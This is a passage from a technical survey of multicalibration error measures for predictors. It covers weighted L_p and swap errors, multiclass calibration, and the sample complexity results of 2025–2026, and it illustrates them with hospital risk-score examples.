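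If harm is proportional to the size of an error, p = 1 is the natural choice. The L_1 error, or ECE, also bounds the average loss from acting on the predictions. In the umbrella example, carrying an umbrella is right if the actual chance of rain, q, is at least 0.1, and the wrong decision adds an average loss of |q − 0.1|. Someone who trusts a forecast v decides wrongly only if v and q are on opposite sides of 0.1, so the loss is at most |v − q|. The average loss over all days is therefore at most the ECE.

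The same argument works for the members of a group, and for other cutoffs as long as the losses from the two kinds of mistake add up to 1. When the hospital holds beds for patients with a predicted risk of at least 50%, it wrongly holds beds for the 100 members whose actual rate is 40%. If an unused bed and a missing bed each count as a loss of 0.5, this raises the average loss over all patients by 0.1 × |0.40 − 0.50| = 0.010, which is below the members' ECE of 0.030. Since the limit holds for every cutoff, it is useful when many people use the same predictions for different decisions.

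If the aim is to reduce squared error, p = 2 fits better. Hu, Schneider and Wu (2026), in *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses*, describe the p = 2 error for the whole population as a form of regret, the squared loss a forecaster could have saved by replacing every prediction of v with another number, chosen separately for each v. The best replacement is the average outcome in the bucket, which saves the squared bias. In the example with ten equal buckets, the error is therefore 0.0004 if the bias is 0.02 in every bucket and 0.004 if it is 0.20 in one bucket.

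When a group makes up only part of a bucket, the error at p = 2 understates the possible saving. For the members in the patient example, it does so by a factor of five.

A larger p is appropriate when every score level must be reliable, for example if a hospital operates on everyone with a risk above 0.9. No bucket can contribute more than the total, so π_v·r_v^p is at most the p-th power of the rooted error. This gives a limit on the error ratio in each bucket:

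r_v ≤ (rooted error) / π_v^(1/p)

Suppose that the rooted error is 0.02 and that 1% of patients have a risk score in the highest bucket. The table shows the limit for that bucket, and what it implies for a group that makes up a fifth of the patients there:

| p | Largest possible error ratio | Largest possible conditional bias for the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No limit | No limit |
| 2 | 0.20 | No limit |
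| 4 | 0.063 | 0.32 |
| Limit as p grows | 0.02 | 0.10 |

At p = 2, the group's predictions in this bucket could have the largest possible error. Even in the limit of large p, the error could be as high as 0.10, five times the rooted error, because the group makes up a fifth of the bucket. Anyone who needs a reliable bound for the group itself should measure its conditional bias in that bucket directly, with enough data.

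### Swap multicalibration

The weighted L_p error chooses one group and adds up that group's errors across all buckets. If the errors fall on a different group in each bucket, as in the case that worried Dwork and colleagues, they never accumulate. Gopalan, Kim and Reingold (2023), in *Swap Agnostic Learning, or Characterizing Omniprediction via Multicalibration*, introduced a stronger condition, swap multicalibration, that chooses the worst group separately in each bucket. They defined it for p = 1, and the version for general p is

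Σ_v max over g of |B(v,g)|^p / π_v^(p−1)

The only change is that the maximum is now inside the sum. The swap error is never smaller than the ordinary error, because in each bucket the worst group's term is at least as large as the term of any one group chosen in advance.

In the patient example, the ordinary and swap errors are equal because members and non-members have equal errors in each bucket. Suppose instead there are ten equal buckets and ten groups, and each group has an error ratio of 0.10 in a bucket of its own and zero elsewhere. At p = 1, the ordinary error is 0.01 and the swap error is 0.10. With m buckets, the swap error is at most m times the ordinary error, because no single bucket's term can exceed the ordinary error.

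This gap matters less at high p, because on the rooted scale it is at most a factor of m^(1/p). With ten buckets, that bound is 10 at p = 1, 3.2 at p = 2 and 1.8 at p = 4. As p goes to infinity, the gap disappears, because the largest error ratio is the same whether the maximum is taken first over groups or first over buckets.

Swap multicalibration is named after swap regret, the reduction in loss from consistently replacing one prediction with another. Gopalan, Kim and Reingold consider a game in which a learner chooses a predictor and an adversary then chooses, for each bucket, the function from a given class with the lowest loss there. The learner achieves swap agnostic learning if its predictor does nearly as well as the adversary. They prove that swap agnostic learning is equivalent to swap multicalibration, and that both are equivalent to swap omniprediction, a stronger version of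 omniprediction in which the adversary may also choose a different loss function for each bucket.

The stronger condition often takes no extra work to achieve. Gopalan, Kim and Reingold show that the original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues already produces a swap multicalibrated predictor. The algorithm corrects its predictions whenever any group has a large enough error in any bucket, so it cannot stop while such errors remain, even if they belong to different groups in different buckets.

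The swap error can also be much easier to compute for a regulator or anyone else checking an existing predictor. Okoroafor assumes that the family of groups is too large to list, but a search procedure can find the group with the largest weighted sum over a set of examples. Computing the swap error then takes two searches per bucket, one for the most overpredicted group and one for the most underpredicted.

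The ordinary error is harder to compute because the same group must be used in every bucket, and it may be overpredicted in some and underpredicted in others. The sign that counts as an error in each bucket must be fixed before each search, so an exact calculation tries every combination of signs, which takes 2^m searches for m buckets. With 10 buckets, that is 1,024 searches instead of 20, and with 50 buckets it is about 10¹⁵ instead of 100.

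Okoroafor proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method can closely approximate the ordinary error for every family. For some families, learning a multicalibrated predictor is therefore easier than measuring the error of a given predictor. Fewer than 4m searches can produce a rough estimate, but it may be off by a factor of √m, which is about 7 with 50 buckets.

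The ordinary error does need less data to estimate than the swap error. Let d be the VC dimension of the family of groups, a standard measure of its richness. Okoroafor shows that, up to logarithmic factors, about (d + m)/ε² examples are enough to estimate the ordinary error to within ε, and about d·m/ε² are enough for the swap error. With d = 100 and m = 50, the second number is about 33 times the first.

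### Medians and other quantities

The same family of errors can measure predictions of quantities other than averages. Hu and colleagues replace v − Y with an identification function, whose average is zero exactly when the prediction is correct, and leave the rest of the formula unchanged. For the median, this function is 1{Y ≤ v} − 1/2. If a hospital predicts the median length of stay and 60% of the patients in a bucket stay no longer than predicted, the error ratio for the whole population in that bucket is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10.

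Not every quantity has an identification function. Noarov and Roth proved that a quantity can be multicalibrated only if some loss function makes its true value the best prediction, which rules out the variance on its own. Hu and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of people, one that always has the outcome and one that never does. The variance is 0 for each type, so a perfect predictor gives everyone 0. But this puts everyone in the same bucket, where the outcomes have a variance of 0.25, so the perfect predictor fails the test.

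For medians, the error ratio measures how many outcomes are on the wrong side of the prediction, not how far away they are. Hu, Schneider and Wu instead define the error by how much a better prediction would reduce the loss. Suppose lengths of stay are scaled from 0 to 1 and everyone in a bucket has a predicted median of 0.50. If 60% of the actual values are 0.49 and 40% are 0.51, changing the prediction to 0.49 lowers the average absolute error by 0.002. If the values are 0.10 and 0.90 instead, changing the prediction to 0.10 lowers the error by 0.08, forty times as much. The error ratio is 0.10 in both cases. For averages, the two definitions agree at p = 2.

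### The multiclass version

Bairaktari and Nguyen (2025), in *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓp Error*, use a similar name for a different measure. Their predictor gives each person a probability for every one of k classes, such as ten possible diagnoses. A bucket contains the people whose lists of probabilities round to the same list. If B(v,j) is the bucket bias for class j in bucket v, the error is

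( Σ_v Σ_j |B(v,j)|^p )^(1/p)

There are no groups, and the sum does not divide by the bucket mass. In terms of the error ratio, a bucket contributes (π_v·r_v)^p, while the weighted L_p error uses π_v·r_v^p. The multiclass formula therefore raises the bucket mass to the power p as well, which reduces the weight of small buckets. The two measures are equal at p = 1, and then they move in opposite directions. Applied to the members' two bucket biases in the patient example, they give:

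| p | Rooted weighted L_p error | Multiclass formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0300 | 0.0300 |
| 2 | 0.0316 | 0.0224 |
| 4 | 0.0341 | 0.0203 |
| Limit as p grows | 0.0400 | 0.0200 |

As p grows, the multiclass formula approaches the older maximum, max |B|. If all buckets have the same mass, both measures give more weight to concentrated errors as p rises. They differ on rare buckets. In the example where predictions were wrong by 0.50 for 1% of the population, the rooted weighted error rose from 0.005 to 0.50 as p grew, but the multiclass formula would give 0.005 at every p.

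Bairaktari and Nguyen chose this weighting because predictions for many classes create very many buckets. With ten diagnoses and each probability rounded to a multiple of 0.1, each diagnosis has 11 possible values, which gives about 26 billion combinations. At most 184,756 of these can come from probabilities that add up to 1, which is still far too many to estimate one by one. They object that a measure based on the largest conditional error may depend on a bucket so rare that no practical sample would contain it.

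Under their formula, an algorithm can safely ignore rare buckets whenever p is above 1. Suppose that it ignores every bucket with mass below t. Each bias in those buckets is less than t, and the absolute biases over all buckets and classes add up to at most 2. The ignored buckets therefore contribute at most 2t^(p−1) to the sum inside the parentheses. For this to be no more than ε^p, the cutoff can be

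t = (ε^p / 2)^(1/(p−1))

At most 1/t buckets can have a mass of t or more. For ε = 0.1, this maximum is 200 buckets at p = 2, 27 at p = 4 and 10 in the limit of large p, however many classes there are. At p = 1.1, it is about 10¹⁴, and at p = 1 there is no such cutoff. Ignoring rare buckets weakens the guarantee. In the limit of large p with ε = 0.1, predictions can be completely wrong in any bucket that holds less than a tenth of the population.

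## How much data each p requires, 2025–2026

The choice of p also affects how much data a learner needs. The sample complexity of an error measure is the number of examples the best learner needs to bring the error down to ε, with probability at least 2/3, for every population and every family of groups up to a given size. This is the worst case, so fewer examples are enough for many real datasets.

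In *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (April 2026), Collina, Lu, Noarov and Roth showed that reaching a weighted L_p error of ε takes about ε^(−3/p) examples for p between 1 and 2. For p above 2, they proved only that about ε^(−(p+1)/p) examples are enough. The number of groups can grow as fast as any fixed power of 1/ε. These rates, and the numerical examples based on them, ignore constants and logarithmic factors.

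### The same accuracy at different values of p

At first sight, a larger p looks much cheaper. With ε = 0.05, the formula gives 8,000 examples at p = 1 and only 89 at p = 2. But a tolerance of 0.05 is far looser at p = 2, where it allows an error ratio of 0.22 in every bucket. A fair comparison holds the rooted error fixed. If η is the rooted error, then ε = η^p, and substituting this into the two rates gives

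(η^p)^(−3/p) = η^(−3) for p from 1 to 2, and (η^p)^(−(p+1)/p) = η^(−(p+1)) for p above 2

| p | Examples for L_p error ε | At ε = 0.05 | Examples for rooted error η | At η = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ε^(−3) | 8,000 | η^(−3) | 8,000 |
| 2 | ε^(−3/2) | 89 | η^(−3) | 8,000 |
| 3 | at most ε^(−4/3) | 54 | at most η^(−4) | 160,000 |
| 4 | at most ε^(−5/4) | 42 | at most η^(−5) | 3.2 million |

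On the rooted scale, then, the amount of data required is the same from p = 1 to p = 2, apart from logarithmic factors. The guarantee is stricter at p = 2, because the rooted error never falls as p rises. A predictor that meets the target at p = 2 therefore also meets it at p = 1. The logarithmic factors are somewhat larger at p = 2, where the proven bound grows with the 3/2 power of the logarithm of the number of groups.

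For the same reason, meeting the target at p = 4 takes at least as many examples as at p = 1. The number needed for a rooted error of 0.05 is somewhere between 8,000 and 3.2 million.

### What the groups add to the cost

Plain calibration needs only about ε^(−2) examples, or 400 for an error of 0.05, because the learner can estimate the outcome rate of the whole population and predict that rate for everyone.

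A fixed number of groups does not change the exponent. The learner can divide the population into k cells, each containing people who belong to exactly the same groups, and predict the observed rate in each cell. A cell with a share π of the population contains about nπ of the n examples, so its observed rate is off by about 1/√(nπ). Weighting each cell's error by π and adding them gives a total error of at most √(k/n), so the learner needs about k/ε² examples for an error of ε. The patients divide into two cells, members and others, so an error of 0.05 requires about 800 examples.

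However, the number of cells can double with each new group. Five groups can produce 32 cells, which would take 12,800 examples, more than the 8,000 that suffice for any family of moderate size. The ε^(−3) rate therefore matters when the number of groups grows as the tolerance shrinks. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* shows that this rate is unavoidable even when the number of groups grows very slowly, as a power of log(1/ε).

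Before 2026, the known bounds were far apart. The best lower bound for randomized predictors was the ε^(−2) of plain calibration, and Gibbs and Tibshirani had shown in 2025 that deterministic ones need at least ε^(−5/2). Among the upper bounds, an online algorithm from *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (2025), by Noarov, Ramalingam, Roth and Xie, leads to ε^(−3). Earlier algorithms do much worse after conversion to ECE:

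| Algorithm | Error measure in the original guarantee | Exponent of 1/ε for ECE | Examples at ECE 0.05 | Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hébert-Johnson and colleagues | Conditional bias, with exemptions | 7 | 1.28 billion | Deterministic |
| Gupta and colleagues | Largest bucket bias | 4 | 160,000 | Randomized |
| Gopalan, Kim and colleagues | Largest bucket bias, as full multicalibration | 8 | 25.6 billion | Deterministic |
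| Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues | Weighted squared error | 10 | 10 trillion | Deterministic |
| Haghtalab and colleagues | Largest bucket bias | 4 | 160,000 | Randomized |
| Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues | Total error over buckets | 3 | 8,000 | Randomized |

Much of the difference comes from converting each error measure to ECE. Haghtalab and colleagues' method needs about 1/α² examples to keep every bucket bias below α, but an ECE of ε requires α to be about ε², which raises the exponent from 2 to 4. Globus-Harris and colleagues' method needs about α^(−5) examples for a weighted squared error of α, and the same substitution raises the exponent from 5 to 10. The optimal exponent for weighted squared error is 3/2, so the conversion doesn't explain the whole gap.

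### A staircase of outcome rates

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* constructs a difficult population to prove that no learner can beat ε^(−3). The population has m equally common types of individual, arranged in pairs. The first type in each pair has a known outcome rate, and these rates rise in equal steps from pair to pair. The second type's rate is unknown to the learner, but is either the same as the first's or slightly higher.

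For example, with 16 types and rates between 0.25 and 0.75, the first type has a rate of 0.2500 and the second has either 0.2500 or 0.2539. The third has 0.2656 and the fourth has either 0.2656 or 0.2695. The possible increase within each pair, γ, is 1/(16m), a quarter of the step from one pair to the next. The rates never fall from one type to the next.

A learner that only had to be calibrated overall could ignore the staircase and predict the average rate for everyone. The family of groups has to rule this out. Among people who receive a prediction of 0.30, the prediction is too high for types with rates below 0.30 and too low for types with rates above it. Because the types are in order, a single threshold separates the two. If errors below the threshold were counted with a plus sign and errors above it with a minus sign, every term would be positive, and the sum over all predictions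 would be the average distance between prediction and true rate.

Multicalibration bounds this sum only if groups in the family can reproduce the thresholds. Using one group per threshold would not work well, because each prediction has its own threshold, while the ECE measures a single group's error across all the buckets. With m thresholds, the proof would require adding m separate bounds, and the result would be too weak to use.

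The proof instead uses only about log⁴ m groups, whose weighted sums approximate every threshold at once. It builds them as follows:

1. Split the types below a threshold into blocks whose sizes are powers of two. The first 11 types, for example, form blocks of 8, 2 and 1.
2. Give every block of a given size a code, a short list of plus and minus signs, chosen so that any two codes agree in about half of their positions.
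3. For each position, make one group of the types whose block has a plus there and another of the types whose block has a minus.

To pick out one block, multiply the signs at each position by that block's own code and take the average. The result is 1 inside the block and close to 0 in every other block of the same size. Adding the blocks below a threshold reproduces the threshold to within 1/4, which is accurate enough. Since the weights in these sums add up to only about log m, the proof can show that

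average distance from the true rates ≤ 6(1 + log₂ m) × multicalibration error

On this population, a predictor with low multicalibration error must therefore be accurate for most types, and we can use an accurate predictor to identify which of the second types have the higher rate. To make this identification reliable, the proof uses only a subset of the possible patterns, chosen so that any two differ in at least an eighth of the pairs. Two such patterns are at least γ/16 apart on average, so a predictor within γ/64 of the truth is closer to the right pattern than to any other.

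The number of patterns in the selection still grows exponentially with m, so identifying the right one takes an amount of information proportional to m. Each example supplies very little, because outcomes with rates that differ by γ are hard to tell apart. Their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how distinguishable two distributions are, is about γ², or 1/m². Fano's inequality limits how often anyone can pick the right possibility out of many with limited information. Here it implies that the learner needs about

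m ÷ (1/m²) = m³ examples

The proof can take m to be about 1/ε, so the number of examples required is about ε^(−3). Ignoring constants, 20 types whose possible rates differ by 1/20 would take about 400 examples each, or 8,000 in total. For p up to 2, the rest of the result follows from Hölder's inequality. A weighted L_p error of ε guarantees an ECE of at most ε^(1/p), and replacing ε with ε^(1/p) in ε^(−3) gives ε^(−3/p).

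The population is simple, with one ordered feature and rates that never fall, so the difficulty comes from the groups. But the constants in the proof are so large that the smallest staircase, which has 16 types, yields a bound only for errors below about 0.000002. The theorem shows how quickly the amount of data required grows as the tolerance shrinks, and the figure of 8,000 for an error of 0.05 only illustrates that growth.

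### Averaging an online forecaster

The matching upper bound starts with a forecaster that takes the examples one at a time. Before each example, it has a rule that gives every individual a distribution over K prediction values. It applies the rule, observes the outcome and adjusts the rule for the next round. After T examples, the learner averages all T rules into one predictor. For a new individual, this predictor picks one of the T rules at random and draws a value from the distribution that rule gives them.

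This works because the forecaster fixes each rule before it meets the next example, so every example is a fair test of the current rule. Good and bad luck in these tests mostly cancel over T rounds. The ECE adds absolute values, however, so the proof has to cover every combination of positive and negative errors over the K buckets, which is 2^K combinations for each group. As a result, the true error may exceed the error recorded during the rounds by about √((K + log|G|)/T), where |G| is the number of groups. The recorded error consists of a similar noise term and a rounding error of about 1/K. For a moderate number of groups, the total is about

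1/K + √(K/T)

More buckets reduce the first term and increase the second. The two terms are equal when the number of buckets, K, is T^(1/3), where T is the number of examples. Their sum is then about T^(−1/3). With 8,000 examples, the forecaster uses 20 buckets and each term is 0.05.

When p is above 1, the formula divides by a power of the bucket mass, and an estimate of a very small mass can be badly wrong. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* therefore separates light buckets from heavy ones, with the boundary at a mass of about 1/T. A light bucket contributes at most its own mass to the L_p error, so together the light buckets add at most about K/T. A heavy bucket receives enough examples for its observed mass to be within a factor of two of the true one. Noise in its bucket bias is about √(π_v/T), which contributes about

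(π_v/T)^(p/2) / π_v^(p−1) = T^(−p/2) × π_v^(1−p/2)

For p below 2, the last exponent is positive, so smaller buckets contribute less. At p = 2, bucket size makes no difference. In both cases the noise adds up to at most (K/T)^(p/2), and choosing T^(1/3) buckets still works. Above p = 2, the exponent is negative, so the smallest buckets contribute the most.

With 8,000 examples, a bucket that received only one has a mass of about 1/8,000. Its prediction could be almost completely wrong, which would add about 0.000125 to the L_p error. For a rooted error of 0.05, the total allowed at p = 2 is 0.0025, enough for 20 such buckets. At p = 4 the total allowed is 0.00000625, and a single such bucket would contribute 20 times that. The proof has to allow for K such buckets. Balancing K/T against a rounding error of K^(−p) gives T^(1/(p+1)) buckets, so a rooted error of η requires on the order of η^(−(p+1))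 examples. For an error of 0.05 at p = 4, that means 20 buckets and 3.2 million examples.

A better algorithm might avoid rare buckets, or a harder population might make them unavoidable. The staircase does not settle which, because all its types are equally common. As of early December 2026, no later paper appears to have closed the gap above p = 2.

### Forecasting against an adversary

In online forecasting, an adversary may choose the individuals and outcomes to make the forecaster fail, and the error is totaled over T rounds. Luo and colleagues had reached a total error of T^(1/3) at p = 2 and T^(2/3) at p = 1, where the best earlier bound for the swap error was T^(7/8). Hu and colleagues extended these rates from linear functions to much more general families and to every p. Their algorithm's total error is about T^(1−p/3) for p from 1 to 2 and T^(1/(p+1)) for larger p. *The Sample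 Complexity of Multicalibration* builds its general upper bound on this algorithm.

| p | Total error after T rounds | Total at T = 8,000 | Average per round | Rooted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(2/3) | 400 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | T^(1/3) | 20 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| 4 | T^(1/5) | 6 | 0.00075 | 0.17 |

The bounds on total error fall as p rises, but the p-th root of the average is the same at p = 1 and p = 2 and more than three times as large at p = 4. These bounds hold for the swap error, and therefore for the ordinary error too. At p = 2, they improve greatly on earlier bounds for general families. Over a million rounds, the new algorithm has a bound of 100, compared with about 32,000 for the previous efficient algorithm and 1,000 for an inefficient one.

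*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* proved in January 2026 that, at p = 1, no forecaster can guarantee an error of lower order than T^(2/3) over T rounds, even with only three groups. In its proof, the forecaster knows the true probability of the event in each round, and these probabilities cycle through about T^(1/3) values between 1/4 and 3/4. Over 8,000 rounds, each of 20 values comes up 400 times. A forecaster that always reports the true probability still accumulates an error at each value, because the number of times the event happens differs from its expected value by about √400 = 20. Over 20 values, the total error is about 400, which is T^(2/3).

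A forecaster that only has to be calibrated overall can reduce this total by misreporting probabilities. If outcomes have so far run above one predicted value, it can predict that value again on rounds where the true probability is lower, so that the errors cancel. A 2025 algorithm by Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues uses such cancellations to make the total grow slightly more slowly than T^(2/3).

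The three groups keep overpredictions from canceling underpredictions by sorting rounds according to the prediction. The first group contains predictions that are too high by at least a margin of about T^(−1/3), the second contains those that are too low by at least that margin, and the third contains the rest. If the forecaster misreports in a fixed share of rounds, the error in one of the first two groups is about T × T^(−1/3) = T^(2/3). If it rarely misreports, ordinary noise accumulates in the third group, and the total error is still about T^(2/3).

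In most applications, group membership depends on facts about the individual, not on the prediction. For such groups, the paper's proof of nearly the same bound needs about log³ T groups. A fixed number of groups would not be enough, because the forecaster could run a separate calibrated forecast for each combination of groups.

The average error for multicalibration is thus about T^(−1/3) both online against an adversary and with a fixed random sample. Plain calibration, by contrast, is harder against an adversary. A random sample gives an error of about T^(−1/2), while the total error online must grow at least as fast as T^0.54389, so the average error is at least about T^(−0.456).

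### Randomized and deterministic predictors

The averaged predictor can give two identical patients different risks, or the same patient a different risk on a second visit, which makes it hard to audit and to defend as fair. In April 2026 it was unclear whether a deterministic predictor could do as well, since the best known method needed about ε^(−6) examples for an error of ε, or 64 million for an error of 0.05. Two months later, *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) showed that one could for p = 1, using only about ε^(−3) examples.

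The obvious way to make a randomized predictor deterministic, which is to draw each prediction once in advance and keep it, can ruin calibration. Noarov and Roth show this with two equally common types of people, one that never has the outcome and one that always does. A randomized predictor gives the first type 1/3 with probability 2/3 and 2/3 with probability 1/3, and does the reverse for the second type. A third of the people who receive 1/3 have the outcome, as do two thirds of those who receive 2/3, so the ECE is zero. Fixing one of these two values for each type raises the ECE to at least 1/6. For instance, if both types get 1/3, half of the people have the outcome and the ECE is 1/6.

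Fixing the draws is harmless if every type is rare, because thousands of independent draws average out. If a type is very common, the learner can estimate its outcome rate directly. With 8,000 examples and a target ε of 0.05, fixing the draws works for types below about 0.0125% of the population. Direct estimation needs about 400 examples of a type, so it works only for types that make up at least 5% of the population. Neither method works for types between those limits, and closing the gap by collecting more data would take about ε^(−5) examples, or 3.2 million.

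The learner first uses the sample to compute a confidence interval for each type's outcome rate. The interval is about ±0.05 for a type with 400 examples, about ±0.20 for one with 25, and the whole range from 0 to 1 for one that appears at most once. The online forecaster may then choose only predictions in or near that interval. For common types, the random draw is between nearly equal values, so it hardly matters which one the learner keeps. The values may be far apart for rare types, but few people belong to each of those.

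The new algorithm also depends less on the number of groups. The April bound multiplied ε^(−3) by log|G|, whereas this one is

(1/ε + log|G|) / ε²

For a million groups and an error of 0.05, the product is about 110,000 and the new bound is about 13,500. But the guarantee is for ECE and does not by itself establish the rate ε^(−3/p) for deterministic predictors at larger p.

Randomization does reduce the number of examples needed for a weaker condition. In *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026) studied predictors that are calibrated over the whole population and right on average in each group, but need not be calibrated within each group. With a moderate number of groups, randomized predictors need about ε^(−5/2) examples and deterministic ones about ε^(−8/3), or roughly 1,800 and 2,900 at an error of ε = 0.05.

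The advantage comes from better rounding. A score of 0.43 on a grid of tenths would normally become 0.4. The randomized predictor reports 0.4 with probability 0.7 and 0.5 with probability 0.3, so the average stays at 0.43 and the group averages do not change. Suitably spaced grid points also make most calibration errors at neighboring points cancel, which reduces the rounding error from about 1/K to 1/K². Balancing 1/K² against √(K/T) gives an error of T^(−2/5) instead of T^(−1/3). The advantage shrinks as the family of groups grows, and once log|G| reaches about 1/ε, both kinds of predictor need ε^(−3) examples, as many as full multicalibration.

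### Families too large to list

The methods above that learn from about ε^(−3) examples have to go through every group in the family, which is impossible if the family is very large. A family with VC dimension 100 contains at least 2^100 groups, about 10³⁰. Okoroafor considers learners that can access the family only through an optimization oracle, the same search procedure that made the swap error easy to compute.

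For a family of VC dimension d, a learner limited to a reasonable number of searches needs about d/ε³ examples, while one with unlimited computing power needs about 1/ε³ + d/ε². At d = 100 and ε = 0.05, that is 800,000 and 48,000 examples. When d is at least about 1/ε, no learner with that limit on searches can manage with fewer than about d/ε³. Earlier methods of the same kind needed far more examples, at least ε^(−7). The new algorithm is efficient mainly in theory, because its bound on the number of searches is d/ε⁶, or 6.4 billion in this example.

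Swap multicalibration needs about d/ε³ examples even with unlimited computing power. The worst group may differ across the roughly 1/ε buckets, so the learner in effect must handle a family of groups 1/ε times as rich.

### Learning a predictor and checking one

Shabat, Cohen and Mansour's *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration* (2020) addresses a different problem, which is how many examples are needed for the measured error of every predictor in a chosen class to be close to its true error. For a finite class, this number grows only logarithmically with the number of predictors.

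Such a result does not guarantee that the class contains a good predictor. Suppose the class has two predictors, one that gives every patient an admission risk of 0.8 and another that gives 0.9. If 40% of patients are admitted, the predictors' errors are 0.4 and 0.5, and a few hundred patients are enough to measure both errors accurately. The lower bound of ε^(−3) applies to finding a predictor with a small error, whatever class it comes from.

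Checking an existing predictor can take less data than learning a new one. For a family with d = 10 and ε = 0.05, Okoroafor's bound for estimating the ordinary error of a predictor with only two values, like the one for the patients, is 4,800 examples. The corresponding figure for learning with unlimited computing power is 12,000. The advantage disappears when the predictor uses about 1/ε values.

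### Quantiles and linked quantities

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* extends the exponent 3/p from averages to quantiles, such as the median, and to expectiles, which resemble averages but weight overprediction and underprediction differently. For quantiles, the upper bound requires that outcomes not be concentrated at single values, because rounding a prediction could then cause a large error. If half of all patients stay in the hospital for exactly three days, rounding a predicted median from 2.9 days to 3 raises the share of stays at or below it by 50 percentage points.

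The variance cannot be multicalibrated on its own, but it can be multicalibrated together with the average, because people with different averages then fall into different buckets. In *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) studied chains of quantities in which each is clearly defined once the earlier ones are known. Their example is a hospital that predicts a patient's average length of stay, its variance and its skewness, which measures how lopsided the distribution is. Two groups of patients may have the same average and variance even though only one includes occasional very long stays.

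Predicting a chain of k quantities takes about ε^(−(k+2)) examples at p = 1, and the paper proves matching upper and lower bounds for k of 2 or more. The exponent grows with k because people share a bucket only if all k of their predictions agree, so each added quantity multiplies the number of buckets. With 20 values for each quantity and about 400 examples per bucket, one quantity takes 8,000 examples, two take 160,000 and three take 3.2 million. The two-quantity figure would apply, for example, to a hospital that predicts both the length of stay that 95% of patients do not exceed and the average stay of the remaining 5%.
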